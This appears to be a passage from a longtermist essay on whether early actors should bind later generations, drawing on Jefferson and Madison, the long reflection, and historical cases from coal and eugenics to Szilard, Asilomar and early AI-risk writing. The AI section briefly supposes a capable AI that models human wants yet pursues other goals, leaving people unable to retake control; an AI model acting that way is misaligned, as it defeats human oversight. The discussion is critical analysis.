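People argued about how far one generation may bind the next long before anyone spoke of longtermism. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He meant that people may use the earth and live off what it produces, but may not burden it with obligations that outlast them.

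To find out how long an obligation could last, Jefferson used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society with the same number of births each year, where people die at the ages given in the tables. Half of the people over 21 at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson concluded that a debt, a law or a constitution should lapse after about 19 years, because most of the adults who could have agreed to it would be dead. He also thought governments would fight fewer wars if they couldn't borrow for longer than that.

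Jefferson argues from the rights of the living and does not assume that they are wiser than the dead. But his rule would also suit someone who expects later people to know better, because it requires those people to decide again.

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law whenever they like doesn't leave people as free as they would be if the law had expired, because repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people can't easily assemble, their representatives don't represent them equally, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests sway their decisions. A bad law can therefore survive after most people want to be rid of it.

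In his reply to Jefferson of February 1790, Madison accepted that these obstacles make laws hard to repeal, but argued that they would also make laws hard to renew, so good laws would lapse along with bad ones. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, and as each expiry date approached, property would lose value and people would have less reason to work steadily. Shrewd speculators would gain at everyone else's expense. A constitution that expired on a fixed date might leave the country without a government for a time, and would never acquire the respect people have for old institutions.

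Madison also denied that the living owe the dead nothing for the earth they inherit. Nature provided only the unimproved land, he argued, and earlier generations made the improvements. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion does so partly for people not yet born, who can fairly pay some of the cost. He thought this might be true of most of the debt the United States then owed. He considered a debt fair if the burdens it passed on did not exceed the benefits, and he suspected that few national debts would meet that test.

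Some invented numbers show where the two men differ. Suppose a legislature fails three times in ten to repeal or renew a law when it should, and 80% of laws are still good after 19 years. If laws last until repealed, 6% of all laws stay in force when they shouldn't, while under Jefferson's rule, where laws expire unless renewed, 24% lapse when they shouldn't. His rule is then better only if keeping a bad law does more than four times as much harm as losing a good one. This is the break-even condition for acting at all, p > h/(1 + h), applied to old laws.

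Legislatures now use both sunset clauses and amendment clauses to keep laws open to change. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which makes sense when people doubt the law from the start or expect circumstances to change. Jefferson proposed a form of this for copyrights and patents, which he wanted to expire after 19 years instead of 14. An amendment clause keeps a law in force but lets later people change it if enough of them agree. Amending the United States Constitution usually takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 states can preserve a rule that all the others reject.

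The same constitution fixed a moral outcome for twenty years by preventing Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruling out any earlier amendment on the point. Without that end date, ending the trade would have required an amendment, which the slave states might have blocked. An early actor who feels she must settle a moral question can likewise limit the damage from her own mistakes by setting a date when the decision expires.

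### Is survival an option worth keeping?

Preventing extinction looks like the clearest case of keeping options open, because extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can still decide later that civilisation should not continue or should not spread into space. But survival also makes terrible futures possible, so someone who works to prevent extinction is assuming that the future is worth having on the whole. Bostrom himself says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, since one catastrophe might prevent a worse one.

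That assumption may depend on difficult moral questions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, first suppose that humanity takes its present way of life to other planets, along with farmed and wild animals. In their model, this future is good overall if an animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons. If it counts in proportion to the square root of that number, small animals matter more, and the future is bad overall because it contains so many wild animals whose lives are mostly suffering. Changing some of the model's many doubtful assumptions would reverse the answer again.

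If we can't tell whether humanity should settle space, one response is to leave the decision to our descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this argument is weak, even though they favour reducing the risk of extinction. People wise and unselfish enough to stay out of space for moral reasons would probably act fairly humanely if they did settle it. The worst futures are likely to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not give up space however much harm they did there.

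*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, by Lukas Gloor, makes the same complaint from the standpoint of people who care most about preventing suffering. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes it at length. Gloor thinks that if thoughtful altruists control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He worries that events may pass a point of no return before such people are in control. The option to stop would then be useless, because nobody with the power to stop would want to.

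Suppose settling space has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1. Careful successors would find out which is true and, in the bad case, stay home, which is worth 0. The option to stay raises the value of their future from 0.6 to 0.8. Careless successors would go regardless, and their future is worth −0.5 on average. If our successors have a 50% chance of being careful, humanity's survival is worth 0.15, of which 0.1 is option value. If the chance is only 30%, survival is worth −0.11 and the option value falls to 0.06, so the option is worth less when we have more reason to fear the future.

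Even careful successors may not share the early actor's aims. One reader of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* pointed out that keeping humanity's options open differs from keeping one's own open, because humanity may want things one finds horrifying, such as harsh retribution. He compared the situation to machines whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips pausing to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Rozendal (2019) calls the option value of survival "neither clearly positive, nor big" in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*.

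Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some danger would remain even after long reflection, and our descendants might discover that they could prevent the greatest source of suffering only by acting.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give better reasons for preferring survival. Future agents will probably value some of the things we value, or things we are indifferent to, and are very unlikely to seek exactly what we think is bad. If humanity disappeared, another species, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead and do it worse. Work to prevent extinction also tends to make smaller disasters less likely and to improve cooperation between countries. They conclude that the expected value of this work ranges from neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others.

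So someone who wants to prevent extinction needs an opinion about what her successors will be like, and she can't avoid this by saying that they will decide. But she only needs to think that people will use their power more for good than for harm, which is a much rougher judgement than deciding which future is best. People who give special weight to suffering may still reject it. The critics quoted here want early actors to spend more on improving the future that survivors would have, and none of them recommends making extinction more likely.

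### Who would run the long reflection?

Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would be a disaster. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he points out that irreversible change is normal. Many people make small choices in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control over people's lives than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks only a world government could do it.

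He also expects the pause to change people's values. Those who grew up in a static world devoted to discussion would come to think a static world was right. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block the ending, and the pause might last forever.

Other critics doubt that humanity could get that far or would learn much if it did. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether we could eliminate existential risks without making momentous and irreversible decisions along the way, when the reflection is supposed to come before such decisions. He also doubts that anyone can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress would weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress, in which case waiting would lower p. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests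 that, besides taking time to think, people need to correct their flaws, including their failure to notice how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. It adds that the attempt may not succeed.

Ord anticipated part of Hanson's criticism. He warned that a single, uniform world state might increase existential risk by becoming totalitarian or locking in bad values. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Those rules may be enough for existential security, but Hanson argues that preventing all irreversible change would require much more.

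Some defenders reply that a society could still make changes that were very hard to undo, as long as undoing them remained possible and people kept looking for the truth. But if difficulty doesn't count, almost any change short of extinction can be undone, so the rule wouldn't delay most of the changes it was meant to delay.

Pausing a few decisions while the rest of life goes on changing would be more practical. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, have suggested an agreement not to settle other star systems yet. Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. MacAskill's move from the long reflection to viatopia also makes the idea easier to defend, because a viatopia does not have to be a world where everything stops. But he does not yet say in his essay what it would be like instead.

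Hanson's fear of a permanent veto is a larger version of Jefferson's complaint about repeal, and Jefferson's remedy would help. If a pause ended every 19 years unless people renewed it, and each renewal had a 99% chance of passing, the pause would have about a 59% chance of lasting a thousand years but only about a 0.5% chance of lasting ten thousand. A pause that people can easily end will therefore probably be much shorter than some of its supporters want. To guarantee ten thousand years, its founders would have to stop later generations from ending it, which would lock in the founders' own opinion about how long people should think.

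### If someone else is about to decide

The objection is strongest against actions that fix an outcome, because they replace the judgement of later generations with that of people today. Anyone who accepts that later generations will judge better can defend such actions only if those generations may never get the chance to decide.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and shares of resources might be locked in this century, shaping civilisation indefinitely. Early actors could then do lasting good by influencing what gets locked in, as well as by preventing catastrophes, which the paper uses as an argument against maxipok. The possibility of lock-in also makes it harder to stay neutral. If others are about to settle a question permanently, an early actor who declines to take part leaves the decision to them.

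Suppose that if she holds back, there is a 50% chance the question stays open for her successors, which is worth 0.6, and a 50% chance a rival fixes an answer worth −0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.05 on average, less than the 0.2 she gets by fixing her own answer. It now seems right for her to impose her values, even though they are no better than before.

Her rival can make the same calculation, using his own values and his low opinion of hers. If both act on it, each gives the other a good reason to be afraid, and one of them ends up deciding for everyone. By their own estimates, both would do better under an enforceable agreement that neither will settle the question, because leaving it open is worth 0.6 to each. They can want this agreement without agreeing about the best future or even being confident of their own views. But each has to believe that the other will keep to it, and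 because that is a judgement about people alive now, they can't leave it to later generations.

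## What happened to people who acted early?

The argument so far has relied mostly on estimates and invented numbers. But people have tried before to help later generations with problems they only partly understood, and we know how some of those attempts turned out. For each of the six cases below, we ask what the people involved knew, what they got wrong in fact or in values, what they achieved, and what would have been lost by waiting. In five of the cases people acted early, and in the other Benjamin Franklin chose to wait.

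### The exhaustion of British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep growing on cheap coal. The country was burning about 80 million tonnes a year, and that figure had been rising by about 3.5% annually. At that rate, Britain would need about 500 million tonnes in 1911 and 2.5 billion in 1961. Jevons thought that deeper mining would make coal so expensive that Britain would lose its lead in manufacturing. He did not expect the mines to run empty, and called them "literally inexhaustible".

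Jevons's main advance was to take growth in coal consumption into account. Several earlier estimates had given British coal another 300 or 400 years (Madureira 2012, *The Anxiety of Abundance*). Many geologists and mine owners rejected his conclusion because they expected deeper seams, new coalfields and less waste to make up the shortfall.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, used the book to argue for paying off the national debt. In an April 1866 speech, which socialscience.international's *When John Stuart Mill Cited William Stanley Jevons* quotes, he said that his generation and the next one or two were probably the only ones that would ever be able to pay. He compared the country to a man who inherits a mortgaged estate with a rich mine, spends everything the mine earns, and leaves his children the mortgage.

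William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, took up the argument in his budget speech a few weeks later (Hansard, *The Financial Statement*). Once another country could mine coal more cheaply, he said, workers and capital would leave Britain. The national debt of about £800 million would then fall on land and buildings, which could not leave. A new fuel would not restore Britain's lead, because its rivals could use it too.

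Gladstone's proposal was much smaller than his argument suggested. He wanted to pay off £24 million, or 3% of the debt, by 1885, with further steps to follow. Later that month he told the Commons that the plan did not depend on coal. According to Hansard, he thought that what was known about coal called for attention but was not yet good enough "to warrant very precise conclusions". The government fell that summer, and the new Chancellor, Benjamin Disraeli, dropped the bill so that he could pay for extra spending, chiefly on converting the army's small arms. Hansard also records that Gladstone did not oppose him. A similar bill was before Parliament the next year. *Terminable Annuities*, a chapter in a history of the national debt, treats Jevons's book as only one of several reasons why Parliament paid more attention to the debt after 1860.

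Jevons was right about a good deal. British coal production peaked around 1913, partly because of rising mining costs and foreign competition, and Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) argues that he foresaw the industry's fate. But by 1961 the country was using only about 200 million tonnes of coal, less than a tenth of what his growth rate implied. He had considered petroleum, but assumed that people would have to make it from coal. The economist John Kay thinks it absurd to blame him for not foreseeing the oil fields of Saudi Arabia, but does blame him for making recommendations with more confidence than his knowledge justified.

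Mill's more important mistake was to infer that later generations would be less able to pay. People in Britain are now several times richer than they were in 1866, so waiting would have cost them very little, and paying early meant taxing poorer people to benefit richer ones. War borrowing later outweighed the repayments. Gladstone had warned that a long war would increase the debt about ten times as fast as Parliament reduced it in peacetime. The debt fell to about £650 million by 1914, then rose above £7 billion by 1920.

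Gladstone's argument also depended on valuing Britain's lead over other countries. Someone who cared equally about everyone would count cheap American coal as a gain. If Parliament had rationed coal in 1866, that might still have been the right decision, because burning coal releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. This was the best reason to burn less coal, but nobody in the debate gave it because scientists had only just discovered the effect.

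### Eugenics

Francis Galton thought that human abilities were largely inherited and that society could improve them by influencing who had children. He invented the word "eugenics" for this programme in 1883. In a 1904 lecture he said, "What nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly." Many of his followers believed they took future generations seriously when others did not.

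The evidence was poor from the start. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton counted the eminent relatives of eminent men and found that close relatives were much more often eminent than distant ones. Wealth and family connections could also explain this pattern. He tried to rule this out by arguing that the adopted kinsmen of popes had similar advantages but rarely distinguished themselves. He admitted, though, that he had not studied those families with special care. He also ranked races by ability and placed his own well above Africans.

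Galton warned in 1904 that "overzeal leading to hasty action would do harm". He worried that early failures would discredit eugenics, and he wanted more study first. He mostly favoured encouraging talented people to marry young, but by 1908 he was also recommending "stern compulsion" to stop some people, including habitual criminals and paupers, from having children.

Governments went much further. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the United States Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered around 250,000 people with disabilities. Galton was not responsible for all of this, because German racial hygiene had sources of its own, but he had helped make eugenics respectable.

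Much of the science was false, and some of it was false in ways that people could calculate at the time. Suppose a trait appears only in people who inherit a certain gene from both parents. If q is the share of all copies of the gene that are of this kind, the trait appears in q² of the population. If nobody with the trait has children, then after n generations q falls to

q / (1 + nq)

In 1917, the geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation showing that eugenics would take 22 generations, or about 600 years, to reduce a trait from one person in 100 to one in 1,000, because most copies of the gene are in people who don't show the trait. Even this calculation was too favourable to eugenics, since no single gene causes what people then called feeble-mindedness.

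The movement continued after Punnett's result. The statistician R. A. Fisher replied that selection would still bring a worthwhile reduction in the first generation, about 17% in this example. Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer show in *The hidden science of eugenics* (1995) that many geneticists understood how slow selection would be and supported it anyway. Someone who thought the state should never sterilise people against their will would have opposed the policy whatever the mathematics showed. Its supporters gave little weight to the people who would be sterilised.

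Waiting would have done no harm, because the decline that eugenicists feared was not happening. They expected average intelligence to fall because less able people had larger families. Researchers in Scotland tested nearly every 11-year-old in the country in 1932 and again in 1947, and found that the average score had risen slightly, which was enough to cast serious doubt on the prediction.

But leaving eugenics to the next generation would not have made it safe. Educated people in 1933 knew far more about heredity than Galton had in 1883, and many of them were willing to do worse things. If a donor in 1883 had set her money aside for fifty years in the hope that her heirs would be wiser, it would have gone to people living at the height of the eugenics movement.

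Galton left money to endow a professorship of eugenics at University College London, and two committed eugenicists, Karl Pearson and then Fisher, held it for more than thirty years. The next holder, Lionel Penrose, opposed eugenics and studied the causes of learning disabilities. In 1963 the university renamed the post as a professorship of human genetics. The post had drifted from Galton's values, which was an improvement by our standards.

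### Secrecy about nuclear fission

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered uranium fission. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad he had not begun the search for a chain reaction in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

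When news of fission reached Leo Szilard in January 1939, he did not know whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, but he wanted physicists to stop publishing before they found out. He later recalled that Isidor Rabi took this worry to Enrico Fermi, who called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if the result may kill us. Szilard says that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

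The break-even condition from the section on leverage helps settle their disagreement. If there was a 10% chance that secrecy was necessary, it was worthwhile as long as the harm of needless secrecy was less than a ninth of the good that necessary secrecy would do. Delaying a few papers by some months easily met that condition if it had a real chance of slowing a German bomb.

The campaign only partly worked. Szilard persuaded several colleagues in America to hold back their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Within days, two German chemists wrote to their country's War Office about nuclear explosives. Scientists in Britain and the Soviet Union also took notice.

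Secrecy improved in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water. Fermi's results might have corrected him. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German army may also have thought that purifying graphite would cost too much.

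Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) examines whether the familiar story of Szilard's foresight is true. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted lessons for advanced AI. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a historian of nuclear secrecy, she also pointed out that the 1934 patent is puzzling because patents normally make inventions public.

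Szilard's greatest factual error was believing that Germany might be close to a bomb. This led him to help write Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt. According to Physics World, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. If so, Szilard helped create the danger he had hoped to contain. Grace gives the letter less credit, because the committee Roosevelt set up did little and the American effort accelerated later for other reasons.

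By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard organised a petition in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan unless the Allies first published their peace terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. The petition had no effect. Szilard could influence events when only a few physicists understood the problem, but he could do much less once the government took over.

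Waiting looked more dangerous at the time in this case than in the other five. The opportunity to keep fission secret lasted about three months. Szilard had good reasons for secrecy. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but a physicist in February 1939 could not have known that.

### Asilomar

Around 1970 biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. The dangers had seemed remote because the work was difficult. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* recounts how Janet Mertz then found that a particular enzyme made it easy to join DNA from almost any source. Paul Berg had already postponed an experiment to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into bacteria that live in the human gut.

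In July 1974 Berg and colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had assessed the risks. The following February, more than 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced this pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The rules still forbade the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976.

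Nobody at Asilomar had good evidence about the risk. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw dangers in other people's experiments but not in their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Most experts later thought they had overestimated the danger. When government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, the DNA infected mice much less readily than the virus itself did. By 1979 officials were relaxing the rules, and recombinant DNA research is still not known to have caused an epidemic.

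Grace also studied this case in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), and interviewed Berg and two other biologists, David Baltimore and George Church. The case is weak evidence that people can prevent distant dangers, because the experiments were already possible in 1974 and the danger turned out to be small. The organisers showed, however, that scientists could agree to stop, do some research and then loosen the rules as they learned more. Their caution delayed some useful experiments by a few years, but if the worst fears had been right, waiting for proof could have meant waiting for an outbreak.

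The Asilomar organisers' choice of subject may have been a worse mistake than their estimate of the risk. They concentrated on accidents and deliberately set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons. Containing bacteria reliably in a laboratory does nothing to stop a state that wants to release them. Marken also points out, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, that the scientists at Asilomar largely equated safety with physical containment, which is no help with crops and other organisms that people intend to release.

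### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin changed his will in 1789 to leave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships. Franklin expected each fund to grow to £131,000 in a hundred years, when the city would spend £100,000 of it on public works. He expected the rest to grow to about £4 million over another century, and each city would then share that money with its state.

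Franklin's arithmetic was correct, but he did not fully trust it. He mentioned "the accidents to which all human affairs and projects are subject" and wondered whether he was flattering himself. By 1990 the Boston fund held about $4.5 million and the Philadelphia fund about $2 million. The £4 million Franklin had projected would have been roughly $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

Franklin's main mistake was to assume that young men would keep training under a master and then borrowing to start their own workshops. Factories replaced many of these workshops, so few people qualified for the loans or wanted them. Boston's managers invested most of the money instead, which is one reason their fund did better. Franklin had told his trustees exactly how to use the money for two hundred years, whereas the committee of the Patient Philanthropy Fund can change its plans.

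The funds still did some good. Boston used most of what its fund gained in the first century to help found a technical college, which opened in 1908. But it is less clear that waiting allowed the money to do more. The annual output of the American economy grew from about $190 million in 1790 to almost $6 trillion in 1990. As a share of that output, the Boston fund fell to about a thirtieth of its original level. If the city had spent nothing after the first century and the whole fund had grown at the same rate, the share would still have fallen to about a seventh of that level.

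Franklin also had good uses for the money in his own time. He was president of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society, and two months before he died he signed its petition asking Congress to act against slavery. Nobody knows what another £2,000 would have achieved, and it might well have achieved nothing. But slavery lasted another 75 years in the United States, so if the money could have helped its victims, postponing that help would have done them great harm. On slavery, Franklin's values were ahead of most people's, so he had less reason than Galton to leave the decision to others.

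### AI risk before deep learning

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. At first he wanted to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had rejected that assumption and was trying to make such systems safe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought similar arguments to a much wider audience.

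These writers knew that nothing in physics seemed to rule out machines more capable than people, but they did not know how engineers would build them. By 2018 deep learning had become the main approach, and Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, criticised the published case for expecting a catastrophic accident. That case often relied on a scenario in which a single system became enormously capable in a short time and then received a simple goal, such as making paperclips. In practice, researchers were training systems towards a goal as the systems gradually became more capable. Researchers could also train systems to do things no one could specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so it was unclear why human preferences would be especially hard to learn.

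Readers of the talk disputed some of this. One said that the stories about paperclips were never meant to predict how AI would work. Another said that the danger comes from any difference between an AI's values and ours, even if the AI understands us. Garfinkel's critics had a point, since a system can accurately model what people want and still pursue other goals. But a third reader had suggested that a capable AI might just do what people meant, and four years later someone replied that the AI company Anthropic was trying something similar. Its researchers have a model rewrite its answers to be more ethical, then train it on the results.

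People who work on AI safety have also criticised the early research. In 2020 MIRI said that the main research programme it had started three years earlier had largely failed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, reports that many of them criticised MIRI. However, no MIRI staff were available to take part, and everyone interviewed already accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk.

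The general warning has lasted better than the details, as we would expect from Ord's idea of nearsightedness. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies and many prominent scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most of them had come to this view without adopting the technical research of the 2000s. The early writers were most successful at interesting other people in the problem.

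Some of those people started AI companies. The founders of DeepMind met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding, interested many people in artificial general intelligence, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

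It is hard to say how much harm this did. University researchers and better computer chips were already advancing deep learning by 2012, so someone would probably have built large systems even without these companies. But the warnings do seem to have made some founders more eager to build them, because each hoped to be more responsible than his rivals. Like the people who built the bomb, they had a reason to hurry because they feared that someone worse would get there first.

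If everyone had waited until 2015, the world might have lost little technical work but several years of recruitment. Garfinkel thought that even in 2018 fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. He also worried about "justification drift", in which people keep the same priority while their reasons for it change. He noticed this in himself, as he had once worried mainly about an accident but had come to put more weight on war and political instability. He admitted that this change could be a sensible response to evidence or a sign of motivated reasoning. He still thought the case for working on AI compared well with the alternatives, because so few people were doing it.

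### An Englishman in 1780

Garfinkel also asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the Industrial Revolution go well for people today. Unlike the educated European of 1600, this man could have seen some of the new machines at work, and he might have guessed that they would change the world. Garfinkel doubts that the man could have done much to influence the outcome, because an event can be enormously important even when no one is able to steer it.

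To prevent global warming, the Englishman would have needed to know that carbon dioxide traps heat, which nobody discovered until the 1850s. Even with that knowledge, he could hardly have persuaded Europe to leave its coal in the ground. In the formula, both p and L would have been low.

He could have done something about slavery. British campaigners formed a national committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Slaves grew much of the cotton that the new mills used, so opposing slavery was also a way to influence industrialisation. He could have seen a reason to join the campaigners without predicting the Industrial Revolution, because the wrong was already happening.

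Readers of Garfinkel's talk gave two reasons why AI might be different from earlier technologies. An AI accident might kill everyone, which a steam engine accident could not have done, and safety research might make that less likely. There are also many ways to build an AI but only one good shape for a wheel, so early choices could affect which kind of AI people end up with. Garfinkel agreed that people might eventually hand control to machines and be unable to take it back. But if that took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that anyone today could influence how it happened.

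### How much can six cases show?

Six cases are too few to estimate how often early action goes wrong. If they were a random sample in which one case, eugenics, did enormous harm, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such disasters would run from less than 1% to about 64%. Someone acting early needs a much more precise estimate to choose p and h.

These cases are also far from a random sample. We remember Szilard because nuclear weapons turned out to be possible. Someone who spent the 1930s warning about a physically impossible weapon would be unknown today. Successes can go unnoticed too, since nobody can point to the epidemic that a safety rule prevented. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* searched deliberately and found only six roughly relevant cases, two of which were Szilard and Asilomar.

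Hindsight makes it hard to separate a good decision from a lucky one. Szilard reasoned well about the threat of a German atomic bomb, though Germany was never close to building one, and the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 were sensible to do so even though the danger proved small. Ord (2022) suggests reading the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". People can learn from such an account about problems they had not considered, but not how likely they are to face them.

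We also judge all six cases by our own values. An educated American in 1925 might well have put eugenics on a list of successful examples of foresight. People in 2200 may think some of the verdicts above are just as mistaken.

### Errors of fact and errors of value

With those caveats, errors of value did more damage in these cases than errors of fact, though the errors of fact were often large. Jevons's growth rate implied more than ten times the coal consumption that occurred, and the scientists at Asilomar feared epidemics that never came. But Gladstone responded with a modest plan that the next government could cancel, and the biologists responded with rules that officials could relax. Their mistakes had limited effects because others could reverse their actions and because they did not treat anyone as worthless.

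Eugenics combined two kinds of error, one about heredity and one about what the state may do to people. If Galton's followers had kept their false beliefs about heredity but refused to force anyone, they might have wasted money on grants for talented couples. The sterilisations could have continued even if they had understood heredity perfectly, so long as they still thought the state was entitled to sterilise people for its own purposes. This partly happened, since many geneticists accepted Punnett's mathematics and still supported sterilisation.

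Szilard's case is the main reason for doubt. He had decent values, but if his factual mistake about Germany did bring the atomic bomb closer, it contributed to the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to every later risk of nuclear war. Grace's account suggests that his letter had much less effect than people often assume, but if she is wrong, the comparison is closer.

The factual errors were also corrected sooner than the errors in values. Biologists learned within about five years that their first fears were exaggerated, and two surveys fifteen years apart undermined the prediction of falling intelligence. But American states were still sterilising people under eugenic laws in the 1960s, more than half a century after Indiana began, and values had become worse before they improved. A short delay with some research would have exposed several of the factual errors without correcting the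 values behind eugenics, and people at the time had little way of knowing how long that correction would take.
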